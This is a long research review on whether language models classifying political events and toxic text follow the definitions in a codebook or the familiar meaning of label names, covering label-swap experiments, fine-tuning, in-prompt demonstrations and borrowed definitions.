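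Accuracy can't show whether the model used the definition or the label's name. This matters when two projects define the same word differently. Halterman and Keith give an example in *Codebook LLMs*. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or cause. CAMEO, an older scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. A model that always applies the everyday sense of "protest" will return the same records for both projects, so at least one of them will have the wrong data.

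### How a label swap works

A label swap, like the one that He and colleagues ran on political events, makes the names and the definitions disagree. Here is a swap of three categories from the Pakistani codebook, with shortened definitions:

| Name | Ordinary codebook | Swapped codebook |
|---|---|---|
| ASSASSINATION | An attempt to kill a specific person | A crowd gathers over a political event and violence breaks out |
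| RIOT | Two sizeable groups clash violently | An attempt to kill a specific person |
| VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION | A crowd gathers over a political event and violence breaks out | Two sizeable groups clash violently |

By the swapped codebook, the murder of the imam belongs under RIOT. A model can respond in four ways:

- RIOT: it follows the definition.
- ASSASSINATION: it keeps the original meaning of the name.
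- VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION: it gives another category, which fits neither.
- "MURDER", or two names at once: it gives no valid answer.

Mishra and colleagues attach each category's definition to a different category's name. If category j has name ℓ_j and definition d_j, they attach d_j to ℓ_π(j), where π is a permutation with π(j) ≠ j for every j. For a text that belongs to category j, the answer ℓ_π(j) follows the definition, and ℓ_j follows the name's original meaning. Definition adherence is the share of answers that equal ℓ_π(j). A model that picked names at random from a list of K would score 1/K on average.

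Rearranging a prompt can disrupt a model's answers even when the option names have no meaning of their own, so *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) uses neutral names as a control. It tests typed decision models, which pick one option from a fixed list where each option has a name and a description. In one question, "no" means that a run needs no human attention and "yes" means that a person should inspect it. The test swaps the two descriptions. When the options are named 0 and 1, or A and B, the same swap only changes the order of the descriptions, so any effect comes from the rearrangement itself.

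### Seven tests for a codebook

The swap is one of seven behavioural tests that Halterman and Keith propose in *Codebook LLMs* (*Political Analysis*, 2026). Researchers can run the top four in this table without hand-labelled texts.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a model that follows the codebook does |
|---|---|---|
| Legal names | Asks for a category | Answers only with names from the codebook |
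| Definition recovery | Presents a definition from the codebook, word for word | Returns its name |
| Example recovery | Presents one of the codebook's own examples | Returns its name |
| Order | Reverses or shuffles the entries | Gives the same answers |
| Exclusion rule | Adds an arbitrary exception | Rejects the category only when the exception applies |
| Placeholders | Replaces the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Classifies just as well |
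| Swap | Attaches each definition to another name | Follows the definitions |

The researchers tested small open models on the Pakistani reports. They dropped OLMo 7B because it did so badly on the early tests. Mistral 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B could find a definition or an example in the prompt and return its name. All the models changed some answers when the order of the entries changed.

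The researchers then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B the three harder tests. For the exclusion rule, they added a note to the codebook that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and a sentence supporting elephants to the report. Each case has four versions, with and without the note and with and without the added sentence. The model should reject the category only when both are present, and it passes only if it gets all four versions right. Both models did poorly. Some of the failures are ordinary labelling mistakes, since Mistral 7B labelled only 49% of the reports correctly with the unaltered codebook.

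Scores also fell when placeholders replaced the label names and when the names were swapped. Halterman and Keith show these results in a chart without exact figures, and conclude that the models rely on the meaning of the names.

Swapping label names is a more telling test than replacing them with meaningless placeholders. Names are a legitimate source of information, so removing them can hurt a model's performance even when it is using the definition properly. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) tested small open models on detecting advertising for drugs, gambling and other illicit trade, with labelled examples in the prompt. False alarms rose from 8% to 42% when the labels had no meaning of their own. With swapped names, the model still has all the information it needs but must choose between the name and the definition. The small models that He and colleagues tested did far better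 with placeholders than with swapped names.

The finding that Mistral 7B scored higher with names alone (0.29) than with names and definitions (0.20) also calls for caution. Halterman and Keith suggest that the model may not be fully following the definitions, but the scores are weak evidence about the definitions because both prompts lacked the "output reminder", a closing line that tells the model how to answer. Removing that line from the full codebook lowered the score from 0.53 to 0.42. When Mishra and colleagues gave the same model the same reports with names alone and a closing reminder, it scored 0.44.

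### A small drop that can mean two opposite things

Mohammadi and colleagues tried every assignment of definitions to names. Three names have six possible assignments, only one of them correct, and four names have 24. The table gives the MCC for the correct assignment, then the average MCC for the wrong ones.

| Model | Everyday inference | Well-being | Hate speech | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
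| GPT-4 | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.27 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.09 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

The meaning of these drops depends on how the researchers scored the models' responses to the swapped definitions. If they scored them against the original answers, a model that followed the swapped definitions would lose almost all its points, so a small drop means it kept the original meanings. If they scored them against the remapped answers, a small drop means it followed the definitions.

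On everyday inference, GPT-4's reported average of 0.74 over the five wrong assignments means that it followed the swapped definitions roughly 9% of the time if the marking used the original answers, or roughly 91% of the time if the marking used the remapped answers. This estimate assumes three equally common categories and evenly spread errors. Marked against the original answers, GPT-4 would average 0.83 if it always kept the original meanings, and −0.83/5, or about −0.17, if it applied every swapped definition as accurately as the correct ones. The reported 0.74 lies 9% of the way from 0.83 to −0.17. For well-being, the same rough calculation gives about half under either marking.

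Mohammadi and colleagues never state which answers they scored the models against, but the original benchmark answers are more likely. In their leading example, a doctor and her assistant look through medical manuals, and Llama 3 must decide whether it follows that the doctor is studying. The benchmark answer is "neutral". When the prompt gave the definition of "neutral" for the label "entailment", the model answered "entailment", which is correct under that definition. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a misclassification. They also treat a falling score as a sign that models rely on the definitions, which makes sense only if they scored against the original answers.

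On that reading, the results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that models "generally prioritize the explicit definitions" in the prompt. GPT-4 mostly kept the ordinary meanings of the inference terms and used the definitions more on the specialised tasks. This is consistent with the abstract's statement that models often default to what they already know on general tasks.

The small models' scores support almost no conclusions. Mistral 7B scored 0.05 on hate speech with the correct definitions, so putting them under the wrong names could hardly lower its score. On everyday inference with correct definitions, it scored 0.51 in this experiment, 0.40 in a test of definition quality and 0.32 in an experiment that compared giving a definition with giving none. The experiments seem to have worded the definitions differently, and that changed its score by much more than the 0.03 it lost when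 the definitions were under the wrong names.

### When GPT-4 declined to answer

Mohammadi and colleagues also wrote completely wrong definitions. For everyday inference, they defined "entailment" as a pair of sentences that are opposites, "neutral" as a pair that always contradict each other, and "contradiction" as a pair in which the second must be true if the first is. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 identified the inconsistency and declined to classify the pairs. The other three models answered anyway. Llama 3's MCC fell from 0.36 to 0.08 and Mistral 7B's from 0.40 to 0.20, while Phi-3's barely changed.

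The researchers credit GPT-4 with a sophisticated awareness of the conflict and suggest that safety training made it cautious. A simpler reason to decline is that the wrong set of definitions describes both "entailment" and "neutral" as contradiction, and has no label for sentences that neither support nor contradict each other. Given such a pair, a careful person would also ask what the codebook meant. A label-swap test would count that response as no valid answer, though it may be the most useful one to a researcher who has made a mistake.

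GPT-4 did answer when given wrong definitions on the other three tasks, but its MCC fell from 0.38 to 0.31 on well-being, from 0.44 to 0.31 on hate speech and from 0.32 to 0.13 on fact-checking.

### Three political codebooks with every definition moved

Mishra and colleagues (2026) report the four outcomes separately, which removes the doubt about marking. They used the American protest reports, with eight categories, the Pakistani reports, with 12, and sentences from party manifestos, with 49 policy categories such as WELFARE_POSITIVE and MARKET_REGULATION. Mistral 7B classified 1,000 texts from each collection under ten reshuffles, each of which moved every definition to a different label. The last column of the table shows the definition adherence of a model that picked categories at random.

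| Texts | Followed the definition | Kept the original meaning | Another category | No valid answer | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Pakistani violence | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

Mistral followed the definitions less often than chance on the protest reports, and only slightly more often than chance on the other two collections.

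The definitions did affect the model's answers, though. In Halterman and Keith's tests, Mistral labelled 63% of the protest reports and 49% of the Pakistani ones correctly with the original codebook. After the definitions were swapped, it still gave 56% of the protest reports their original label, which suggests that the definitions made little difference there. Mishra and colleagues point to informative names such as "rally" and "march" as a possible reason. But on the Pakistani reports, the share with the original label dropped to 21%, and nearly two thirds of the answers fitted neither the name nor the definition.

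Contradictions in the codebook may explain some of that confusion and some of the low adherence on the Pakistani reports. Mishra and colleagues moved each entry to its new label with its clarifications and examples unchanged. The Pakistani entries mention categories by name. In the one for assassination, the imam's murder "is an ASSASSINATION" because the killers seem to have targeted him, so the entry contradicts itself under a new name. Another team, He and colleagues, warned of the same flaw in their own swap test.

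To see whether a larger model would do better, Mishra and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, a much bigger open model from December 2024, along with two more small models. This test used one reshuffle and 200 texts from each collection. Each cell gives the share of answers that followed the definition, then the share that kept the original meaning.

| Model | American protests | Pakistani violence | Party manifestos |
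|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% / 56.0% | 6.0% / 15.5% | 3.0% / 28.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.0% / 45.5% | 18.0% / 32.5% | 7.0% / 31.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 17.5% / 29.0% | 4.0% / 8.5% | 2.5% / 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% / 57.0% | 24.5% / 45.0% | 0.0% / 49.5% |

The 70B model gave fewer answers that fitted neither guide on the protests and the Pakistani reports. But it followed the definitions no more often than Llama 3 8B on the protests, and it did not follow them in any of the 200 manifesto texts. Mistral's adherence on the protests was 10.75% over ten reshuffles and 16.5% on this reshuffle, so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

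Results from outside political science are similar. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that when a label contradicted its definition, accuracy on classification tasks fell by 55 percentage points for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 for Mistral 7B.

### What fine-tuning teaches

When a model does badly with a codebook in its prompt, Halterman and Keith recommend fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on texts that people have labelled. Fine-tuning raised Mistral 7B's weighted F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82. They describe fine-tuning as a way to improve a model's ability to follow instructions, but leave open whether a model tuned on one codebook would do better with another.

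Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of the three collections, then repeated the swap on the same texts with the same ten reshuffles. Scores with the ordinary codebook improved in all six combinations of model and collection. With the swapped codebook, the models kept the original meaning more often than before fine-tuning in all 60 comparisons, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points across the six combinations. Definition adherence fell by 3 to 4 points on the protests for both models and rose reliably only for Llama on the manifestos, by 2 points.

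One would expect this from the training data. Every name in it has its original meaning, so a model can get all the training answers right by learning which texts go with which names, without using the definitions. A researcher who fine-tunes a model and then revises the codebook may find that the model keeps applying the old one, and that the new definitions change its answers less than they would have before fine-tuning.

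Models can learn the opposite habit from different training data. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares three versions of a typed decision model, one of them trained on data with randomised option names.

| Version | Correct with ordinary names | After a swap: followed the description | After a swap: followed the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 69.9% | 29.8% | 52.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.4% | 33.1% | 58.8% |
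| Fine-tuning with randomised names | 87.5% | 82.0% | 10.9% |

Because the names were randomised, only the descriptions reliably showed what each label meant, and the model learned to use them without losing accuracy on ordinary names. This suggests that, at least in this kind of model, low adherence comes from training rather than a fixed limit. Nobody appears to have tried training with randomised names on long codebooks like the political ones.

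### Definitions against examples

Researchers often add demonstrations to the prompt instead of fine-tuning. For each text to be classified, Mishra and colleagues put the 8 to 20 most similar training texts in the prompt with their labels. With the codebook also in the prompt, this raised Mistral 7B's weighted F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on the Pakistani reports and from 0.40 to 0.55 on the manifestos, but by only 0.02 on the protests.

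To find out how much the model contributed, they replaced it with a simple vote that returns the most common label among the same similar texts. The vote uses no definitions, yet it recovered 74% to 75% of the gain on the manifestos and 88% to 93% on the Pakistani reports. Most of the improvement could therefore be obtained from the labels of the similar texts alone.

Mistral was more accurate than the vote among similar texts' labels when those labels were closely split. On the quarter of manifesto sentences where the two leading labels were closest in votes, Mistral was right 47.6% of the time and the vote 28.9%. Where all the similar texts had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral 83.1%.

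One manifesto sentence shows how the examples can pull. The Welsh party Plaid Cymru writes that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. The human label is MARKET_REGULATION, and the prompt contained that category's definition and one example of it. Mistral answered ECONOMIC_GROWTH_POSITIVE, the label of the most similar example. (The human label isn't obvious either.)

Mishra and colleagues then put the definitions and the demonstrations in conflict. They kept the same similar texts in the prompt and changed the labels on them, the names attached to the definitions, or both. The category names themselves stayed as they were. These are Mistral's weighted F1 scores when every category changed its label:

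| Definitions | Labels on the examples | Marked against | American protests | Pakistani violence | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original answers | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Original | Changed | Original answers | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Changed | Original | Changed answers | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Changed | Changed | Changed answers | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

When only the examples' labels changed, the names and definitions still agreed, but the examples overrode both on most of the Pakistani reports. When only the definitions changed, Mistral almost never followed them. Its scores mostly recovered once the examples matched the changed definitions.

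Mishra and colleagues conclude that matching examples help a model follow new definitions. The answers fit the new codebook, but the model may be copying the examples. The simple vote gets the same score whatever the categories are called, so it would still reach 0.65 on the protests, 0.76 on the Pakistani reports and 0.52 on the manifestos. Mistral scored lower than that when given both the right definitions and the right examples.

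The larger model resisted misleading examples better. In a milder test, Mishra and colleagues swapped just two labels on the examples, such as PROTEST and RALLY, and counted how many of the model's answers in either category switched to the other. Without a codebook, 69% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers switched on the protests and 71% on the manifestos. With the codebook in the prompt, only 20% and 9% did. For Mistral, the codebook reduced switching from 64% to 44% on the protests and from 45% to 26% on the manifestos. On the Pakistani reports, where the swapped labels were ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM, the codebook barely helped, and 79% of the 70B model's answers still switched. The codebook prompt also lists the category names, which the other prompt left out, so the definitions may not account for all of the improvement.

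A moderation team that revises its definition of harassment should relabel its stored examples at the same time, or a model may keep applying the old policy.

### Is a swap a fair test?

A codebook definition usually settles where a familiar category ends, for instance that a fight between a crowd and the police is not a riot. It rarely gives a label an unrelated meaning, such as making "riot" mean the murder of one person. A label swap leaves the category boundaries unchanged and tests whether a model can override the familiar meaning of a word. Mishra and colleagues accept this, and describe their reshuffles as a diagnostic that doesn't test whether models can learn new boundaries. A model could fail every swap and still apply a sensible definition of "riot" quite well. Its failures might even be reasonable, since a swapped definition can look like an error in the codebook.

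Familiar names account for part of the failure. Mishra and colleagues exchanged the definitions of PROTEST and RALLY but left the old labels on the examples. When they replaced the familiar names with neutral identifiers, agreement with the new definitions rose from a weighted F1 of 0.22 to 0.48 for Mistral and from 0.28 to 0.45 for the 70B model. On the Pakistani reports it rose by only 0.03. A researcher whose definition differs from common usage may therefore do better with an invented name than a familiar one, at least if the familiar word is likely to appear in the texts.

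Still, some of the evidence comes from cases closer to normal use. The elephant rule keeps the name's meaning and adds an exclusion, as codebooks often do, and the two small models failed that too. The slightly wrong definitions that Mohammadi and colleagues wrote are even closer. One makes "entailment" mean that the second sentence is possibly true given the first, rather than necessarily true. A doctor looking through manuals is possibly studying, so a model that applied this definition literally should have moved such pairs from "neutral" to "entailment" and scored lower on the benchmark. GPT-4's MCC was 0.83 whether it was given the correct definitions or the slightly wrong ones. It seems to have kept the usual boundary, although the altered definition of "neutral", a sentence that is partly true given the first, was loose enough to fit many of the same pairs.

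People might also follow a label's name instead of its definition. In the Stroop effect, people are slower and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A coder who had to label hundreds of murders RIOT would probably make occasional mistakes. But coders can check the codebook for each case, and it's hard to believe that a trained coder would follow the definitions only 3% to 13% of the time. Nobody appears to have measured this, and Halterman and Keith, Mohammadi and colleagues, and Mishra and colleagues report no human scores on their altered codebooks.

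A fairer test would use two real definitions of the same word and only the texts on which they disagree. For example, a rally in support of a mayor counts as a protest under the Crowd Counting Consortium's rule but not under CAMEO's. A model that follows definitions should change its answer when the definition changes. People could take the same test without suspecting an error in the codebook.

The results are also old. The strongest models tested were Llama 3.3 70B and the 2023 version of GPT-4, and no published study appears to have tested a leading 2026 model with swapped labels. GPT-5.4 does respond to individual rules. Anglin and colleagues found that a rule narrowing "negative core beliefs" made it more precise and less inclusive, as expected. That is some reason to think that newer models follow definitions more closely, but it doesn't show what they do when a definition contradicts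 a familiar name.

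## The concept a model already has, and how far a prompt changes it

Except in label swaps like those of Mishra and colleagues, people usually want a word like "toxic" to mean something only slightly different from what the model assumes. A gaming company may count any insult that spoils a match as toxic, while a hate speech researcher may count only attacks on people for their race, religion or another part of their identity. "You're useless, uninstall the game" is toxic by the company's definition but not by the researcher's. Without a definition, a model uses the concept it already has, so the effect of adding one depends on what that concept is and how far the prompt can change it.

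In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tried to measure both the concept a model already has and how far a prompt changes it. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, none newer than early 2025. The main texts came from five datasets with different definitions: tweets labelled for hate speech, tweets labelled for offensive language (OLID), game chat (GameTox), comments on Fox News articles and forum comments (Jigsaw). Each model classified 1,000 texts from each dataset.

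### Comparing a model's description with a dataset's definition

To find a model's prior concept, the researchers asked it to describe, in its own words, what content qualifies as toxic, or as whatever the dataset's task name was. They then computed embeddings of the description and of the dataset's definition. If the two embeddings are u and v, the match between them is their cosine similarity:

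match = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A match of 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, which suggests that the texts have very similar meanings. Because the score depends on the embedding model, the researchers averaged the scores from six of them. The method needs no labelled texts, so someone could use it to choose a model before starting a project.

A model might also do well because it saw the texts during training. To check this, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a text, asked for a continuation and measured how closely it resembled the real ending. The table shows the average match and overlap with the real ending for six of the models. Both would be 1 for identical texts.

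| Dataset | Match with the definition | Overlap with the real ending | Accuracy with the name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter hate speech | 0.80 | 0.05 | 90.1% |
| GameTox | 0.78 | 0.00 | 90.2% |
| OLID | 0.71 | 0.06 | 75.1% |
| Fox News | 0.65 | 0.06 | 72.3% |
| Jigsaw | 0.46 | 0.08 | 70.5% |

Accuracy is highest where the match is highest, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Jigsaw may be hard to classify regardless of the match. Its match may also be low because its definition is a single sentence, while the other definitions are longer and include exclusions.

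A partial correlation removes these differences between datasets. It subtracts each dataset's average match from each model's match on that dataset, does the same for accuracy, and measures how closely the remainders rise and fall together. This tests whether the models that describe a concept more like the dataset's definition also classify that dataset's texts better than other models do. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

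Casanova and colleagues added a second Jigsaw collection and compared match with accuracy across 54 pairs of a model and a dataset. The correlation was 0.74 before they controlled for the dataset and 0.41 afterwards. Three measures of memorised text correlated with accuracy at −0.71 to −0.80 before the control and −0.15 to −0.19 afterwards. Memorisation had looked harmful mainly because the models reproduced more text from the harder datasets.

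The partial correlation of 0.41 is moderate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.62, and accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy that remains within datasets. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. One alternative explanation is that more capable models both write better descriptions and classify better. Controlling for the dataset does not rule this out.

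The correlation also stayed positive when the prompt contained the dataset's definition, and it was 0.53 with a definition and four demonstrations. If the definition had replaced the prior concept, the models' starting points should have mattered little. This is some evidence that the prior concept still influences the answers, though general ability could produce the same pattern.

### Is the described concept the one the model uses?

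A model's description of toxicity may differ from the rule it follows when it answers. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly. The correlation with accuracy suggests that the descriptions partly reflect the concept the model uses, but a better measure would rely on what the model does.

Melis and colleagues inferred from their hate-speech experiments that Mistral 7B's concept of hate speech is close to offensive language in general. In their first round of tests, the model did best with no definition or with a loose one that covers any content conveying "malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual". The inference is doubtful, because a model with such a broad concept should flag too much, but Mistral more often missed hate speech. In the second round, it also did better with some definitions that were more detailed.

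*Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) describes a more direct method for words that set a style, such as "enthusiastic." It measures how a model's output changes when the word is in the prompt, and represents that change as a vector. Comparing the vectors for two words shows whether the model treats them as similar, which can then be checked against people's judgments. Someone could adapt this to task names by measuring how a model's labels change when "toxic" replaces "hateful" in the prompt.

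### What a fuller prompt corrects and what it spoils

Fuller prompts made little difference to average accuracy in the toxicity experiments. The table also gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for classifying a text as toxic.

| Prompt | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
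| Name only | 80.3% | 0.868 |
| The dataset's definition | 82.0% | 0.864 |
| Four demonstrations | 81.5% | 0.874 |
| Definition and four demonstrations | 81.6% | 0.874 |
| Demonstrations chosen by software | 80.2% | 0.865 |
| Definition and demonstrations chosen by software | 81.5% | 0.872 |

The definition raised the scores of eight of the nine models, by amounts ranging from 0.8 points for Mistral 7B to 3.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, and lowered Qwen 2.5 72B's score by 1.1. The average gain of 2.2 points given in the paper's text covers the six models in its main analysis. The average AUC did not rise, which suggests that the definition mostly changed where the models drew the line between toxic and harmless and did little to help them tell the two apart.

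A definition in the prompt can change many answers while raising accuracy only slightly, because it corrects some errors and makes some correct answers wrong. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 texts and gets 800 right when the prompt only names the concept. If adding a definition corrects 35% of the 200 errors (70 answers) and makes 6% of the 800 correct answers wrong (48 answers), the model gets 822 right, or 82.2%. That is a net gain of 22 from 118 changed answers.

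These invented numbers are close to the real ones. The datasets' own definitions changed 11.3% of the answers and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. With only two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so the definitions must have corrected about 6.5% of all answers and made about 4.8% wrong. They therefore fixed roughly 33% of the errors and reversed roughly 6% of the correct answers.

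If a is the accuracy with the name only, r the rescue rate and s the share of correct answers spoiled, then

new accuracy = a + r(1 − a) − s·a

A model that starts at 95% accuracy and has the same rates would fall to about 91%, because it has few errors to rescue and many correct answers to spoil. A stronger model may well have different rates. But a definition that rescues 35% of errors would help a model at 95% only if it spoiled fewer than 1.9% of the correct answers.

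Casanova and colleagues emphasise that only 34.8% of the errors were rescued overall. Their counts imply that this figure pools eight prompts per dataset, five of which contain a definition from a different dataset, so it doesn't measure how well good prompts work. However, the estimate for the right definition alone is similar.

Prompts were less likely to correct errors that models had made with high confidence. Each model reported its confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. Prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors with a reported confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those above 90. A model that answered at random would correct half its errors and change half its correct answers to wrong ones.

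Prompting the models again didn't help much. For each pairing of six models with the five datasets, the researchers took 100 errors and added demonstrations, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider. After all three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of the errors, and 8.5% of the high-confidence ones. The prompt at each turn included the model's earlier answers and confidence scores, which may have encouraged it to repeat itself.

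### Errors that may be correct answers

Some of the errors that no prompt could change may be correct answers marked against wrong labels, like those in BigCloneBench.

*DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) trained small classifiers on six hate-speech datasets and tested whether they had learned what each dataset's definition describes. Most had learned it only in part. In one dataset, whose definition allows men to be targets of hate speech, one comment calling men "trash" is labelled as hate but two similar comments are not. The paper also cites earlier work that found doubtful labels in the Twitter dataset that Casanova and colleagues used.

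*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a review of 597 apparent classifier errors on HateXplain, another hate-speech dataset, in which two researchers judged 335 of the labels problematic. They reviewed only cases where the label and the classifier disagreed, so the figure may not hold for the rest of the dataset. Still, if more than half the apparent errors in a toxicity dataset have doubtful labels, a rescue rate of 35% could be near the best that a faithful model can achieve.

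Casanova and colleagues repeated their analysis on the second Jigsaw collection, whose makers tried to reduce bias in labels for comments that mention identity groups. Rescue rates ranged from 25% to 38%, so that bias is an unlikely explanation, but labels can depart from a definition in other ways.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a test that could show whether a model misunderstands a category name or the dataset uses the name in an unusual way. The dataset sorts scanned documents into 16 categories, and its "budget" category includes cheque stubs and requests for campaign contributions. One prompt gives only the category names, another adds dictionary definitions, and a third describes what the annotators put in each category. If only the third prompt helped, the model probably understood the ordinary meanings of the names but not how the dataset uses them.

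### Tasks other than toxicity

Prompts had a much larger effect when Casanova and colleagues tested the nine models on irony in tweets and on whether sentences from reviews are subjective. Average accuracy was 65.1% with only the concept's name, 68.5% with a definition and 78.8% with four demonstrations. The demonstrations corrected 45% of the errors. On the toxicity datasets, four demonstrations had raised accuracy by only 1.2 points.

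The researchers see the same pattern in both results because most errors remained. But a gain of nearly 14 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that prompts can do little. Toxicity may be a special case because developers train chat models to recognise and avoid harmful text, which could give them an unusually firm prior concept of toxicity. Casanova and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of safety training from other causes, as all their models had been further trained to follow instructions.

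### Borrowed definitions

To see what models do with the wrong definition, the researchers gave them definitions from other datasets. Narrow definitions count only attacks on identity. Medium ones also include insults and profanity, and broad ones include anything rude, disrespectful or discouraging. In the table, a positive number in the fourth column means the models flagged too many texts, and a negative number means they flagged too few.

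| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Answers changed | Over- or under-flagging, in points | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | 11.3% | Reference | 88.1 |
| Fox News hate speech (narrow) | 82.6% | 17.5% | −7.2 | 90.6 |
| Twitter hate speech (narrow) | 78.5% | 23.1% | −12.1 | 88.1 |
| GameTox toxicity (medium) | 79.6% | 15.4% | +0.5 | 86.5 |
| OLID offensive language (medium) | 81.9% | 10.9% | +5.1 | 89.1 |
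| General toxicity (broad) | 81.1% | 9.2% | +8.8 | 85.0 |
| Gaming toxicity (broad) | 76.4% | 13.3% | +13.1 | 88.5 |

The models flagged too few texts when given narrow definitions and too many when given broad ones. A person following the borrowed definitions would do the same. For example, the insult "You're useless, uninstall the game" is toxic by GameTox's own rule, but the Twitter definition excludes insults that don't target identity, so a model that follows it will answer "no" and be marked wrong. These results are good evidence that the scope of a definition affects how models label texts.

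Models scored slightly higher with one wrong definition, taken from the Fox News dataset, than with the right ones (82.6% against 82.0%). The comparison isn't fair, because the average for each borrowed definition leaves out the dataset it came from, and the Fox News comments are among the hardest texts. On the other four datasets, the six models in the main analysis scored about 81.5% with the name only and 81.8% with the Fox News definition. So this definition didn't lower accuracy on average, but the published figures don't show that models did better with it than with the right ones.

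The effect of a borrowed definition varied by dataset. On the Fox News comments, accuracy was 78.4% with the Twitter definition, which is similar to the dataset's own, and 61.6% with the gaming definition. Casanova and colleagues contrast this gap of about 17 points with an average gap of 5 points between models, and conclude that a careful definition matters more than a more capable model. But on the other four datasets, the gap between the best and worst borrowed definitions was only 6 to 8 points, not much more than the gap between models.

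The researchers also argue that prior concepts hold the models back, because accuracy stayed fairly stable even with wrong definitions. But most texts probably get the same label under every definition, since a friendly greeting is never toxic and a racial slur used as an attack nearly always is. Even a model that followed each definition perfectly would therefore keep most of its answers. The persistent confident errors and the lasting correlation with the prior concept are better evidence, with the reservations above.

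A definition can't entirely remove a model's prior concepts, because the model must also interpret the definition's words. The general toxicity definition describes a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment", and people disagree about what all three adjectives mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's instructions for a model that grades political bias. The instructions use terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions understand differently, so the grading model has to pick one reading.

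### Confidence under a wrong definition

The models' reported confidence averaged 87.0 when the prompt gave only the concept's name and between 85.0 and 90.6 with borrowed definitions, and it was highest with the narrow Fox News definition. Casanova and colleagues call this a failure of calibration, meaning the models should have been less sure when the instructions conflicted with what they had learned.

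They also give a more charitable and more convincing reading, in which the score expresses how sure a model is that a text fits the definition it was given. A human coder with the wrong codebook could be just as sure of each answer. Either way, nobody can use these scores to detect a wrong definition in a prompt. The scores were also generally too high, since the models were right only about 80% of the time.

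### Newer models and longer policies

None of the studies of newer models asked the models to describe their concept first, but two show how the models' answers change as the prompt gets more detailed.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested six typed decision models and CoPE, a small model trained to apply written policies, on four hate-speech datasets. They made 28 comparisons between prompts with and without the dataset's definition. Adding the definition significantly improved agreement with the labels in eight comparisons, reduced it in eight and had no clear effect in 12. It changed between 2.8% and 28% of the six decision models' answers. On texts that people had written to fool classifiers, it changed 21% of the answers from one model based on Qwen3.5, correcting the answers for 7% of the texts and making them wrong for 14%.

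The study also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, but only with definitions, so it doesn't show what the definitions added for them. GPT-6 Sol scored a macro-F1 of 0.98 on HateCheck's artificial test cases and 0.68 on real comments from social media. On HateXplain, Luna found 94% of the posts labelled hateful, but only 49% of the posts it flagged had that label. Even with a definition, a strong model can differ widely from the annotators on which posts are hateful.

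*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 on posts from the social network Bluesky. Given only a short description of each category of harm, the models flagged far more random posts than human reviewers did. Adding the platform's reasons and detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate. The models seem to start with a broader concept of harmful content than Bluesky's, and the added detail brings them closer to it. But 95% to 96% of their answers stayed the same, as expected when most posts are harmless. Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so the scores on that set depend on few cases.

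Training a model on one fixed set of categories seems to make it harder for a prompt to change the concept the model already has. Meta's Llama Guard is a version of Llama 4 fine-tuned to detect Meta's own list of harms. On the random posts, it had an F1 of 0.14 with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, while the ordinary Llama 4 scored 0.44 with the same policy.

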